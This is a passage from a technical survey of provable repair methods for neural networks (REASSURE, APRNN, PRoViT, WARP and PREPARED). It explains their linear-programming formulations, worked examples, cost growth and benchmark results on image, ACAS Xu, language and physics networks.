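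Majd and colleagues do not explain the 85% in detail. A likely cause is that the second rule ties the allowed angle to the previous angle, which is an input. Two inputs in the same region then have different allowed ranges, so a patch computed for one can be wrong for the other. Tao and colleagues constructed this kind of conflict by hand. The third rule allows angles on either side of a forbidden range, so its allowed outputs do not form a single polytope.

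### How the cost grows

Each patch has to contain a description of its region, so its size depends on the whole network. With n inputs, k outputs and s hidden neurons in total, Tao and colleagues count

(n + 1)(k + s) + 1

new parameters per region. For their smallest MNIST network, with 784 inputs, 10 outputs and 200 hidden neurons, this is 785 × 210 + 1 = 164,851, almost twice the 89,610 parameters of the network itself. The table applies the formula to all three networks they repaired on 100 foggy digits:

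| Network (layers × width) | Original parameters | Parameters added per region | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 89,610 | 164,851 | 490 seconds |
| 9 × 100 | 150,210 | 635,851 | 1,503 seconds |
| 9 × 200 | 440,410 | 1,263,851 | 15,356 seconds |

After the repair, the network classified all the listed digits correctly, with no drawdown and no generalisation. Ma and colleagues found much the same in 2025 with 15 kinds of image corruption, and they compared the method to a look-up table. On a network with six layers of 100 neurons, repairing 100 images took 32 minutes on average. Accuracy on clean digits stayed at 96.29%, and accuracy on other corrupted digits rose from 75.26% to 75.39%.

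Both results follow from the small size of the regions. A patch repairs every violation in its region, including undetected ones, as Fu and Li say. But in a space with 784 dimensions, another foggy digit will almost always have a different activation pattern, so the patch neither helps nor harms it. Tao and colleagues also tried an actual look-up table, which stores the listed images with their correct labels. It had the same drawdown and generalisation as REASSURE and took less than a second to build, but unlike REASSURE, it does not cover even slightly altered copies of the listed images.

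The patches also slow down every later prediction. An input's region isn't known in advance, so the repaired network evaluates all the patches each time. Tao and colleagues measured how long the 3 × 100 network took to classify 10,000 digits in one batch on a GPU. The original network took 0.2 seconds, the network repaired by PRDNN took 0.35 and the look-up table took 0.26. For REASSURE, the time grew with the number of repaired points, and the chart for up to 100 points needed a scale reaching 200 seconds.

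Repairing 500 faulty regions in the 9 × 100 network took 2 hours and 46 minutes and increased the network from 150,210 parameters to 318,075,710. Classifying a single image with the repaired network took a minute and used 8 GB of GPU memory. When Tao and colleagues ran REASSURE on 3,187 two-dimensional pieces of a polytope, it did not finish within a day.

Networks with few inputs have much smaller patches. For an ACAS Xu network, the formula gives 1,831 parameters per region, about a seventh of the network's size. But the total grows with the number of faulty regions. If 1% of the roughly 35,000 regions in one of Sotoudeh and Thakur's two-dimensional slices were faulty, the patches would together have about 48 times as many parameters as the network.

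REASSURE guarantees a property over an infinite set only if every region that violates it has a patch, so someone also has to find all the faulty regions. Tao and colleagues note that the tool has no way to search for these regions. An engineer would have to enumerate the regions, as PRDNN does, or run a verifier repeatedly and patch the region of each counterexample. Because there are finitely many regions, the repeated verification would eventually end if each patch worked and left the other patches intact, but every round would make the network larger and harder to verify.

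*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents PatchPro, a later method that attaches patch modules to properties instead of activation patterns, because a single property of high-dimensional inputs can cover a very large number of patterns. PatchPro uses formal verification to guide the repair.

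## APRNN: linear programming over vertices with the architecture unchanged

PRDNN adds a second channel to the network, and REASSURE adds a set of patches. APRNN, the method of Tao and colleagues, changes only the existing weights and biases, so the repaired network runs as fast as the original and existing verifiers can check it. In return, APRNN has the strong restriction that each neuron must be active on the whole input polytope or inactive on all of it.

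### Which parameters may change

The engineer chooses one layer. APRNN may change that layer's weights and biases and the biases of every later layer, but no other weights. Changing only one layer's weights again avoids products of unknowns. The later biases don't create any, because they are added and then multiplied only by known weights. In the running example, choosing the hidden layer gives five unknowns: two weights, two biases and an output bias that starts at 0.

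This still leaves the ReLU cases. APRNN avoids searching through them by fixing one case per neuron in advance:

1. For each input polytope, it chooses a reference point, runs the network on it and records which neurons are active.
2. For each vertex of the polytope, it writes the sum entering each neuron as a linear expression in the unknowns. If the neuron was active at the reference point, the sum must be at least 0, and the neuron passes it on. Otherwise the sum must be at most 0, and the neuron passes on 0.
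3. It requires the output at each vertex to be an allowed one.
4. It solves a linear program for the smallest change, counting both the changes to the parameters and the changes to the outputs at the vertices.

(The paper requires an inactive neuron's sum to be strictly below 0. A linear program cannot express a strict inequality, and both pieces of the ReLU give 0 at that point anyway.)

Point repair uses the same procedure, with each point as a polytope that has one vertex.

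### Why the vertices are enough

Correcting the outputs at the vertices is not enough by itself. In the running example, raising the second weight to 1.2 gave allowed outputs at 0.5 and 1.5 but left violations between 0.8 and 1.

The constraints in step 2 rule this out. In the first hidden layer, the sum entering a neuron is a linear function of x. Every point of the polytope is a weighted average of the vertices, so if the sum is non-negative at all the vertices, it is non-negative on the whole polytope. The neuron is then active there, and its output is linear. The sums entering the next layer are therefore linear functions of x too, and the same argument applies to each layer in turn. This makes the whole network linear on the polytope, so checking the vertices is enough, as it is for each linear region in PRDNN.

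If the engineer chooses a later layer, the argument works only if the earlier layers are already linear on the polytope. APRNN first makes them linear by solving a series of linear programs that impose a single activation pattern on those layers without enforcing the property. A region repair can therefore change weights in several layers, although each linear program changes the weights of only one.

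PRDNN has to list the vertices of all those regions because it leaves their boundaries in place. APRNN moves the boundaries out of the polytope, so it needs only the polytope's own vertices.

### The cost of a single pattern

In the running example, take the midpoint x = 1 as the reference point. The second neuron's sum is exactly 0 there, which APRNN counts as active, so the neuron must be active at both 0.5 and 1.5. With w₂ and b₂ for the changes to its weight and bias, the condition at 0.5 is

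0.5(1 + w₂) − 1 + b₂ ≥ 0, or 0.5w₂ + b₂ ≥ 0.5.

If the objective counts only changes to the parameters, measured in the ℓ1 norm, the optimal solution raises the bias from −1 to −0.5. On the whole interval the network then outputs −x + (x − 0.5) = −0.5, which is well inside the allowed range. The full change of 0.5 is needed to keep the neuron active, and satisfying the property requires no further change. Without the one-pattern rule, a change of 0.2 would be enough.

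The result depends on the reference point, and on whether the engineer cuts the interval into pieces, each with its own pattern:

| Pieces | Second neuron | Smallest repair of the hidden layer | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 1.5] | Active | Second bias to −0.5 | 0.5 |
| [0.5, 1.5] | Inactive | First weight to 0.4, first bias to 0.2, second weight to 2/3 | 1.13 |
| [0.5, 1] and [1, 1.5] | Inactive, then active | First weight to 0.8 | 0.2 |
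| [0.5, 0.8] and [0.8, 1.5] | Inactive, then active | Second bias to −0.8 | 0.2 |

The last two rows are the two minimal repairs from the first section. The rule excludes both when the interval is in one piece, because each keeps a bend inside the interval.

Cutting also adds a constraint. If a neuron is inactive on one piece and active on the next, its sum must be exactly 0 at every corner the two pieces share, so the repaired network can bend only along the cuts. A single well-placed cut solves the problem in one dimension, but in five dimensions nobody knows in advance where to cut, and a fine grid has many corners.

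For a single property, the rule usually flattens the network's function on the region rather than making repair impossible. With many properties or regions, the fixed patterns can conflict, leaving the linear program with no solution. Ma and colleagues consider this the main reason such methods fail on harder tasks. They also argue that having to control every later neuron pushes the changes into the last few layers, which then have to change too much. In one of their tests, removing a backdoor with APRNN reduced accuracy by nearly 40%.

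### What the theorems guarantee

Tao and colleagues prove that any network APRNN returns is linear on each input polytope and satisfies the property at every point of each polytope. They also prove that APRNN runs in time polynomial in the number of vertices, the size of the network and the number of preliminary steps. The property must be a set of linear inequalities on the output.

APRNN requires an activation function with at least one linear piece and a linear condition that keeps a neuron on that piece. ReLU has two such pieces. Hardswish, used in some networks for mobile phones, is 0 below −3, equal to its input above 3 and curved in between. APRNN can repair a Hardswish network, but only by pushing every neuron it has to control out of the curved part. GELU, common in transformers, approaches the lines 0 and x but has no exactly linear piece, so the theorems do not strictly cover it,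 although Tao and colleagues tested it. The proofs are for fully connected layers, but the tool also handles convolutional, pooling and residual layers.

APRNN is sound, but it is complete only when repairing a single point. If it finds no solution, another reference point, layer or way of cutting the region may work. For example, APRNN can repair the three-point specification that REASSURE cannot, if the reference point for the first input comes from a neighbouring region. The repair is minimal only for the chosen pattern, as the table shows.

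### Polynomial in the number of vertices

A box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ vertices:

| Input region | Dimensions | Vertices |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu box | 5 | 32 |
| Largest box repaired around an MNIST image | 16 | 65,536 |
| Box around all pixels of an MNIST image | 784 | about 10²³⁶ |

Every vertex adds one constraint for each neuron that APRNN controls. With 65,536 vertices, a layer of 100 neurons needs 6.6 million constraints, and each has a coefficient for every weight entering its neuron.

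Tao and colleagues measured the growth on a three-layer MNIST network. They let a few pixels of a foggy digit each change by up to 0.1 and required the correct label for every resulting image. Repairs with 16 free pixels took 13,193 seconds on average. When they divided the image into blocks and shifted all the pixels in a block together, they reached 14 dimensions, in 18,552 seconds. Drawdown stayed below one percentage point in every case. Ma and colleagues report that one 16-dimensional repair produces a linear program with over a billion coefficients, which takes more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory to solve. A seventeenth dimension would double the number of vertices.

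The difficulty of handling a polytope depends on its number of vertices, not on the dimension of the input space. In one of the MNIST tests, a polytope with seven vertices is easy to handle even in 784 dimensions.

### Images

For point repair, Tao and colleagues used the same three MNIST networks and 100 foggy digits as in their tests of PRDNN and REASSURE. Each cell gives the drawdown and the generalisation in percentage points, then the repair time:

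| Network (layers × width) | APRNN | PRDNN | REASSURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 1.3 / 31.5 / 5 s | 2.1 / 23.3 / 187 s | 0 / 0 / 490 s |
| 9 × 100 | 2.7 / 19.1 / 92 s | 9.6 / 9.2 / 11 s | 0 / 0 / 1,503 s |
| 9 × 200 | 1.4 / 24.7 / 372 s | 3.9 / 6.6 / 15 s | 0 / 0 / 15,356 s |

APRNN had less drawdown and more generalisation than PRDNN on every network, but it was slower on the two deeper ones. These figures depend heavily on the choice of layer, and both methods edited the weights of the same layer only on the 9 × 100 network. That row is therefore the fairest comparison, and APRNN's advantage there is large. Tao and colleagues attribute better repairs to the extra biases, but they do not test the method without them.

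Repair lowered accuracy much more in networks without ReLU. On three-layer networks, repairing 100 digits lowered accuracy by 25.3 points with Hardswish and 42.2 with GELU, compared with 1.3 for the ReLU network of the same size. This is probably because the repair had to move many neurons out of the curved part of the activation function, which changes the network even where its outputs were correct.

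APRNN also repaired two ImageNet networks on 50 images each, a task on which PRDNN ran out of memory. With foggy photographs, repairing ResNet152 took 44 minutes and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 1.3 points, while repairing VGG19 took 32 minutes and lowered its accuracy by 0.02 points. Accuracy on the images used to test generalisation rose by 19 points for ResNet152 and 23 for VGG19, but this was an easy test because those images were the same photographs with thicker or thinner fog.

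The region repair used polytopes of rotated foggy eights, which PRDNN could only approximate with two-dimensional pieces. Each polytope contains all mixtures of its seven corners, which are copies of one image rotated by −30° to 30°. APRNN repaired the 9 × 100 network for the full polytopes in 59 seconds, with no drawdown. Accuracy on other rotated foggy eights rose by 61 points, compared with 54 for PRDNN's approximation, which took much longer.

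The guarantee does not cover real rotations, because a mixture of two rotated images looks like a double exposure rather than an eight at an angle in between. Accuracy on the same five images at every whole degree rose from 35.8% to 99.3%, which is very good but not a proof. For comparison, Tao and colleagues built a look-up function that checks whether an image lies in one of the polytopes and, if so, returns "8". It takes almost no time to build and gives the same guarantee, but it does not generalise and makes predictions much more slowly. The benefit of a real repair in this test is therefore its effect outside the specified region.

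### ACAS Xu

APRNN can handle five-dimensional boxes directly because they have few enough corners. Tao and colleagues tested it on network N₂,₉ with the same 24 boxes and five safety properties as PRDNN. APRNN took 56 seconds, while PRDNN took 14 minutes. APRNN's repair holds at every point in the boxes, not only at sampled points.

Outside the boxes, APRNN's network satisfied the safety properties at all 169,625 previously unsafe test inputs, compared with 92.6% for PRDNN's. But it became unsafe at 0.60% of the almost 284 million test inputs where the original network had been safe, which is about 1.7 million new violations. The rate for PRDNN's network was 0.45%.

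To exclude new violations as well, Tao and colleagues then made the specification cover the entire input region of all five properties. They divided this region into boxes and each box into 120 simplices, which are the five-dimensional counterparts of triangles and have only six corners each. This gave 27,600 simplices, each with its own pattern. APRNN repaired the network in 102 seconds, and the result provably satisfies all five properties.

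This is the strongest guarantee for ACAS Xu so far in this comparison, and APRNN provides it without running a verifier. But the repaired network is linear on every simplex, so it has at most 27,600 linear pieces in that region, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur's rule of thumb gives about 2.4 trillion for the original. The repair may have replaced a detailed function with a very coarse one, and the paper does not report how often the repaired network still gives the original advisory.

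### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes them through attention layers, which combine information from different patches. Attention multiplies quantities that depend on the input, so APRNN's encoding does not work on these layers. PRoViT, the method in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur, 2024), therefore changes only the output layer. No activation function follows that layer, so the repair needs no activation patterns. PRoViT handles finite lists of images and gives no guarantee for regions.

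Even this linear program is large, because ImageNet has 1,000 labels. The output layer of the transformer ViT-B/16 has 769,000 parameters, and 700 images give about 699,000 comparisons between scores. PRoViT changes only the parameters of the labels that occur in the repair list. It also requires each image's correct label to score higher than the highest score before the repair. Labels outside the list keep their scores, so the correct label scores higher than they do. With 14 labels in the list, the program has 10,766 unknowns and 9,800 comparisons.

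Every repairable list remains repairable under this simplification. Suppose some change to the output layer ranks the correct label first for every image. If we keep only the changes to the listed labels and add the same large constant to all their biases, those labels' scores stay in the same order and all rise above the old maximum. A large constant would ruin the network's other predictions, but the linear program minimises the change.

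PRoViT took 261 seconds to repair 700 images, and the full linear program took 28,115 seconds, 107 times as long. With 800 images, the full program ran out of memory. PRoViT repaired 2,000 images in 1,423 seconds, with a drawdown of 0.12 points.

Nawas and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the output layer until every listed image was correct, and a combination in which the linear program finishes the job after one round of fine-tuning. The table shows the results for another transformer, ViT-L/32, on 2,000 images with four labels. These came from only 20 photographs, with different kinds of weather and small rotations added:

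| Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.01 | 43.8 | 440 s |
| Fine-tuning, output layer | 0.22 | 53.4 | 537 s |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | 0.08 | 49.1 | 541 s |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 76.8 | 24.7 | 8,502 s |

The baseline in the last row leaves the network with an accuracy of about 0.2%, as if it had learned to give only the four labels in the list. Such a collapse is little evidence of how well careful fine-tuning would work. Fine-tuning the output layer alone worked well, and when it succeeds on a finite list, it gives the same guarantee as the linear program, because anyone can run the network on every listed image. The linear program is also certain to either find a repair of that layer or show that none exists.

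Achieving that certainty takes much longer as the number of labels grows. For 2,000 images with 400 labels, the linear program took 42 hours and fine-tuning took 53 seconds. The linear program had a much lower drawdown, 0.12 points compared with 5.7 for fine-tuning, but its generalisation was also lower, at 5.4 points compared with 11.5.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the architecture. With the same 2,000 images as in the table, the linear program lowered ResNet152's accuracy by 11.3 points and VGG19's by only 1.0. Nawas and colleagues conclude that repairing the last layer suits vision transformers particularly well, but they have no theory to explain it. The VGG19 result suggests that the difference between vision transformers and convolutional networks is less clear than they say.

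### Transformer repair in 2026

*RepTran* compares PRoViT with a heuristic that searches for better values for a few hundred suspicious weights and guarantees nothing. On 18 sets of at most 56 misclassified images, PRoViT's linear program took 90% longer on average than the heuristic and broke 22% more correct predictions. It exceeded a limit of 30 minutes on five of the nine sets from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 labels. Combined with fine-tuning, it repaired 5% more unseen mistakes than the heuristic and broke 20% fewer correct predictions, but took 51% longer. All the methods in this test edited a block inside the transformer instead of its output layer, so the times may not be typical of PRoViT as Nawas and colleagues designed it.

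The output layer of a language classifier often has too few weights to make a long list of corrections. A classifier that separates positive from negative reviews, for example, has only two outputs. *WARP* instead edits the layer before the output layer, where the number of unknowns grows with the width of the model. Its linear approximation needs no fixed activation pattern, but it is not exact, so the method checks the real network after the last step. In tests on two language models, *WARP* corrected all listed mistakes and left all protected predictions unchanged.

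*WARP* also gives each corrected text a safety radius. If the score of the correct label leads by a margin g, and L bounds how fast that lead can change, the label stays the same when the vector entering the edited layer shifts by up to g/(2L). This guarantee covers infinitely many vectors, but replacing a single word can move the vector much further, so the radius cannot be used to tell which rewordings are safe.

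## PREPARED: linear programming over bounds instead of vertices

A box around a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ corners but only 1,568 sides, each of which is a lower or upper limit on one pixel. PREPARED (provable editing using parametric linear relaxation), which Tao and Thakur introduced in 2024, works with these limits instead of listing the corners. It passes the limits through the network layer by layer, as interval bound propagation (IBP) does, but treats the weights as unknowns. The bounds on the output then become linear constraints on the new weights, and a linear program finds the smallest weight change that keeps the output bounds inside the allowed range.

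### Bounds with unknown weights

Take an input x between x_low and x_high and an unknown weight w. The product w·x is largest at one end of the range, and the sign of w determines which end. The largest value is therefore the maximum of w·x_low and w·x_high. A linear program cannot contain a maximum directly, but it can contain an extra unknown v with two constraints:

v ≥ w·x_low and v ≥ w·x_high.

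Any v that satisfies both constraints is an upper bound on w·x for the whole range. They are linear in w because x_low and x_high are known numbers. The solver may pick a larger v than necessary, which makes the bound looser but still valid. The lower bound works the same way with ≤ in place of ≥. Adding these bounds over all inputs, plus the bias, gives upper and lower limits on the sum entering a neuron.

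The upper limit after a ReLU is just as easy. If the sum is at most z, the output is at most max(z, 0), so the constraints are

y ≥ z and y ≥ 0.

The lower limit is harder. If the sum is at least z, the output is at least max(z, 0), so a valid lower limit y has to satisfy "y ≤ z or y ≤ 0". That "or" is the case split that makes SMT-based repair slow. PREPARED avoids it by setting

y = c·z,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1, fixed before the program runs. This is valid for either sign of z: c·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. It is exact only if c = 1 and z is not negative, or c = 0 and z is not positive. Making c an unknown would bring back a product of two unknowns.

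Tao and Thakur call the whole set of constraints a parametric linear relaxation. Every solution gives a set of weights and valid bounds for the network with those weights. The relaxations that verifiers use do not have this property. A verifier typically bounds a ReLU from above with a straight line that is valid only over a known range of inputs to the neuron. If the weights before the neuron can change, that range has to cover the inputs that any possible edit could produce, and the line becomes too loose to be useful.

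### Why only one layer's weights can change

In the next layer, the limits on the incoming values are also unknowns. A constraint such as v ≥ w·h_high would multiply two unknowns, w and h_high, and so would not be linear. PREPARED therefore keeps that layer's weights at their original values. Since the sign of each weight is then known, the upper bound uses the upper limit h_high for positive weights and the lower limit h_low for negative ones.

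The biases can still change, so the editable parameters are the same as in APRNN: the weights of one layer, its biases and the biases of every later layer. An edit takes five steps:

1. The engineer chooses the first layer to edit.
2. A bound-propagation tool from verification, such as DeepPoly, computes a box that contains every value that can reach this layer when the input is in P. The earlier layers stay fixed, so this needs no unknowns.
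3. PREPARED writes the constraints for the chosen layer, with unknown weights, and for each later layer, with fixed weights and unknown biases.
4. It requires every output within the final bounds to be an allowed one.
5. A linear program solver minimises the size of the change.

A layer with m inputs and n outputs needs 4mn + 2n constraints when its weights can change. With 784 input pixels and 100 neurons, that is 313,800 constraints, which is large but manageable. These constraints cover a box in which every pixel can vary, while APRNN's largest box around an MNIST image had 16 free dimensions.

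### The running example

Let w and b be the first hidden neuron's weight and bias, u and e the second neuron's, and d an output bias that starts at 0. The input lies in [0.5, 1.5]. Set c to 1 for the first neuron, which is active on the whole interval, and to 0 for the second, which is not. As long as w and u stay positive, the bounds are:

- first neuron: from 0.5w + b to 1.5w + b
- second neuron: from 0 to H, where H ≥ 1.5u + e and H ≥ 0

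The output subtracts the first neuron from the second, so its upper bound combines the first neuron's lower limit with the second's upper limit. The property requires

−(0.5w + b) + H + d ≤ −0.4

−(1.5w + b) + 0 + d ≥ −0.8.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives w + H ≤ 0.4. In the original network, w + H is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

Three changes achieve this at the lowest ℓ1 cost. Lowering the first weight from 1 to 0.4 costs 0.6. Lowering the second weight from 1 to 2/3 brings H to 0 and costs 1/3. Raising the first bias to 0.2 puts the output in the right place and costs 0.2. (Lowering the output bias to −0.2 instead would cost the same.) The total is 17/15, or about 1.13, and the new network is

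f(x) = −ReLU(0.4x + 0.2) + ReLU(2x/3 − 1).

The second neuron is never active on the interval, and the output falls linearly from −0.4 to −0.8. The property holds, but lowering the first weight to 0.8 would have repaired the network with a change of only 0.2.

The repair needs a larger change than necessary because PREPARED treats the two neurons as independent, as IBP does, and 17/15 is also the smallest change that satisfies an IBP bound. No other slopes would reduce it, because c·z is never greater than max(z, 0), so PREPARED's bounds in the edited layers are never tighter than IBP's. The smallest change rises to about 1.47 with c = 0 for both neurons and to 2.4 with c = 1 for both, in which case the repaired network outputs −0.4 on the whole interval. Tao and Thakur require only that each c lie between 0 and 1 and give no rule for choosing it.

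Verifiers optimise such slopes. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, pick any slope for a bounding line and then shift the line until it is valid, so gradient descent can tune the slope without producing a wrong bound. They proved up to 7.8 times as many properties this way as existing methods did. They can tune the slopes because the network's weights are fixed, whereas PREPARED has to choose its slopes before it knows the new weights.

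PREPARED can impose several properties at once, so we can also tighten the bounds by cutting the region into pieces and requiring the property on each. If we cut the interval at x = 1, the smallest change drops from 1.13 to 1. More cuts would reduce it further, but in a region with many dimensions the number of pieces soon becomes too large.

### Sound and fast, but neither complete nor minimal

Tao and Thakur prove that the linear program takes polynomial time in the size of the network and that any network it returns satisfies the property. They also state in the theorem that the result solves the editing problem, whose definition also requires the smallest possible change. Their proof does not show that the change is minimal, and the running example shows that it can be more than five times larger than necessary.

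The method is not complete either. Suppose each parameter of the running example may change by at most 0.2. Lowering the first weight to 0.8 is then an allowed repair, but PREPARED's constraints require a first weight of at most 0.4, so it finds no solution, whichever slopes it uses. Tao and Thakur also limited parameter changes in their tests, but their limit was much looser, at 10 per parameter.

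Without such a limit, the program always has a solution for a single property of a plain feed-forward network. It can set all the weights of the edited layer to 0, so that the output no longer depends on the input, and then choose biases that produce an allowed output. Interval bounds are exact for this constant network. Because the program minimises the change, it will usually find a less drastic repair, but finding any repair for a single property is a weak result. The program can fail when several properties need different outputs in different regions.

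Two more kinds of looseness affect the output constraints. First, PREPARED bounds each output separately. Suppose one score is h and another is h + 0.1, with h anywhere between 0 and 1. The second score is always higher, but the intervals [0, 1] and [0.1, 1.1] overlap, so PREPARED would reject the network.

The second concerns rules with an "or", for which Tao and Thakur use a mixed-integer program. The polynomial-time theorem does not apply to this program. Their encoding also requires the whole output box to satisfy the same alternative. Under φ8, the ACAS Xu rule that allows either of two advisories, the edited network would have to give the same advisory throughout the region.

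### The VNN-COMP benchmarks

VNN-COMP, the yearly contest for neural network verifiers, is a source of networks that need repair. Each benchmark consists of trained networks and formal properties, and contestants have to prove each property or find a counterexample. The networks range from small controllers and ACAS Xu to large image classifiers. Tao and Thakur used the violated properties from 12 of the 15 benchmarks from 2022. They left out two because PREPARED's implementation did not support the sigmoid function, and one because the bound computation ran out of memory.

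The PREPARED paper reports finding no efficient earlier method for the general problem, so it builds its own baselines by adding a verifier to DL2 and APRNN. In each round, the baseline edits the network, then a DL2-style search looks for violations. When the search finds none, the verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the neural network verification contest from 2021 to 2023, checks the property. The loop stops if the proof succeeds. For APRNN, the search also supplies the counterexamples to repair. The test leaves out SABR and STAPS because their implementations handle only robustness.

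In the first task, each method had ten minutes to make a network satisfy one violated property:

| Benchmark | DL2 + verifier | APRNN + verifier | PREPARED | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning controllers | 103 | 84 | 103 | 103 |
| ACAS Xu | 0 | 5 | 47 | 47 |
| CIFAR10 classifiers (cifar2020) | 35 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Two sets of residual networks (sri_resnet) | 16 | 2 | 96 | 96 |
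| MNIST, fully connected | 1 | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| Six others | 30 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| All | 185 | 117 | 423 | 423 |

PREPARED needed at most 45 seconds for any problem and was often 10 to 100 times as fast as the baselines.

In the second task, each method had an hour to make a network satisfy all its properties together, including those it already satisfied. PREPARED succeeded on 62 of 66 networks, DL2 on 45 and APRNN on 48. The gap between the methods is much smaller here because 42 of the 66 networks are from ACAS Xu, where DL2 repaired 38 and APRNN 40. On the other 24 networks, PREPARED repaired 20, DL2 7 and APRNN 8. PREPARED failed on one reinforcement-learning controller and all three networks in the collins_rul_cnn benchmark.

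The ACAS Xu results also show that performance on the first task depends heavily on the time limit. DL2 repaired none of the 47 single violations in ten minutes, but in an hour, with a larger batch size, it made 38 of 42 networks satisfy every property, including each single property. The first table is therefore good evidence that PREPARED is fast, but much weaker evidence that the baselines cannot solve these problems.

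Neither task measured how the repairs affected the rest of the network's behaviour, because VNN-COMP provides no test data for accuracy. This is a serious gap, since a constant network would count as a success in the first task. For ACAS Xu at least, the advisories of the repaired and original networks could have been compared on a grid of inputs, as Boetius and colleagues had done, which requires no labels.

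### Five methods on foggy images

Tao and Thakur measured accuracy on two image classifiers that other researchers had trained with SABR, a CIFAR10 network with 17.2 million parameters and a TinyImageNet network with 51.9 million. The task was to make each network give the correct label for 50 misclassified foggy photographs and for every point in a small box around each one. MN-BaB, a complete verifier, checked the results.

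The tables show how many of the 50 boxes were provably correct after the edit and how much accuracy the network lost, in percentage points. The variants are 200 copies of the same photographs with thicker or thinner fog.

For CIFAR10, the original network was 79.24% accurate, with a certified accuracy of 75.77%:

| Method | Boxes repaired | Accuracy lost | Certified accuracy lost | Variants correct | Time |
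|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 + verifier | 50 | 5.65 | 5.35 | 197 | 4,780 s |
| SABR + verifier | 50 | 22.14 | 23.05 | 200 | 38 s |
| STAPS + verifier | 50 | 21.86 | 21.51 | 197 | 15 s |
| APRNN | 5 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 113 | 20 s |
| PREPARED | 50 | 3.99 | 4.32 | 189 | 88 s |

For TinyImageNet, the original figures were 28.85% and 20.46%:

| Method | Boxes repaired | Accuracy lost | Certified accuracy lost | Variants correct | Time |
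|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 + verifier | 47 | 6.02 | 5.40 | 190 | 4 hours (time limit) |
| SABR + verifier | 50 | 8.61 | 7.08 | 192 | 230 s |
| STAPS + verifier | 50 | 8.01 | 7.32 | 191 | 112 s |
| APRNN | 12 | 0.10 | 1.85 | 115 | 417 s |
| PREPARED | 50 | 0.69 | 3.66 | 149 | 663 s |

Among the methods that repaired all 50 boxes, PREPARED lost the least accuracy on both networks. It still lost almost a fifth of the TinyImageNet network's certified accuracy, and it generalised the least to other fog levels. On CIFAR10, its advantage over DL2 is mainly speed. DL2 took 54 times as long and lost 1.7 points more accuracy, but it got eight more variants right.

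SABR and STAPS lost over 20 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR10. Tao and Thakur searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, and ranked the runs first by the number of boxes repaired and then by validation accuracy. Both methods finished within 40 seconds, so a longer run with smaller updates might have preserved more accuracy, although for SABR the search included lower learning rates than the one they chose. Training on 50 images with a robustness loss seems to be a poor way to make a small correction.

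APRNN cannot list the corners of a box around a whole image, so it presumably repaired only the 50 images. A linear program tends to stop as soon as the correct label scores slightly higher than the others, which would explain why so few of the surrounding boxes were provably correct.

PREPARED's best results on both networks came from editing only the output layer. No ReLU follows that layer, so the new ReLU bounds, a central part of the method, were not used. The linear program only had to choose weights for a linear layer whose inputs have known lower and upper bounds. DeepSaDe solves the same kind of problem with an SMT solver, but PREPARED shows that a linear program is enough for this type of property and works on networks with tens of millions of parameters.

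The boxes are tiny. In the CIFAR10 test, each pixel could move by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary image files store only whole numbers on that scale, so the original is the only image in each box that such a file could store. In the TinyImageNet test, each pixel could move by 1.

### Sentences and flowing rock

The next test used a 12-layer BERT transformer that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative with 84.07% accuracy. The boxes surround the numerical vectors that represent the words, so they cover small shifts in these vectors but not the replacement of one word by another. The verifier, DeepT, is incomplete, so it may have failed to verify some robust sentences.

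| Method | 66 sentences, shift 0.0001: robust / accuracy / time | 26 sentences, shift 0.0005: robust / accuracy / time |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 60 / 84.07% / – | 25 / 84.07% / – |
| DL2 + verifier | 52 / 82.97% / 12,108 s | 23 / 79.67% / 5,610 s |
| APRNN | 61 / 83.47% / 6 s | 23 / 81.32% / 5 s |
| PREPARED | 66 / 83.52% / 981 s | 26 / 82.42% / 326 s |

PREPARED was the only method to make every sentence provably robust, and it lost 0.55 and 1.65 points of accuracy. But it had only six sentences to repair in the first set and one in the second (or two, based on the starting figure in the paper's text rather than its table). The baselines did worse than no edit in three of four cases. PREPARED again edited only the output layer.

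In the last test, a small network learned from a simulation on a grid of 31 by 31 points to predict how rock flows around a rising plume in the Earth's mantle. The predicted flow had to conserve mass, and no rock could cross the boundary. Tao and Thakur first trained the network by ordinary gradient descent, then edited its last three layers so that both conditions would hold for every mixture of the training inputs.

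| Method | Prediction error | Mass error | Boundary error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation data | – | 1.42 × 10⁻¹² | 1.74 × 10⁻¹² | – |
| Gradient descent | 0.26% | 1.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.586 | 395 s |
| DL2 | 1.59% | 1.58 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.08 | 14,674 s |
| Gradient descent, then APRNN | 0.50% | 5.57 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 570 s |
| Gradient descent, then PREPARED | 0.50% | 1.42 × 10⁻¹² | 2.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 684 s |

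The edit almost doubled the prediction error, but it reduced the mass error to the level of the simulation itself.

It is not clear how PREPARED achieved this. Conservation of mass is an equation that links several outputs. If PREPARED bounds each output separately, every combination of values within those bounds can satisfy the equation only if each output's upper and lower bounds are equal. The predicted flow would then be the same for all inputs in the region. The paper does not explain whether the edited network avoids this. A constant flow could still have a low average error if other quantities dominate the error measure.

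### What the solver's tolerance does to the proof

PREPARED's theorem assumes an exact solution to the linear program, but solvers compute with rounded numbers. Tao and Thakur used Gurobi, a commercial solver that by default allows each constraint to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶. Users can tighten this tolerance to 10⁻⁹ but not to zero, according to Gurobi's *FeasibilityTol*. The boundary error in the physics test, 2.29 × 10⁻⁷, is within the default tolerance, which may be why it is not closer to zero.

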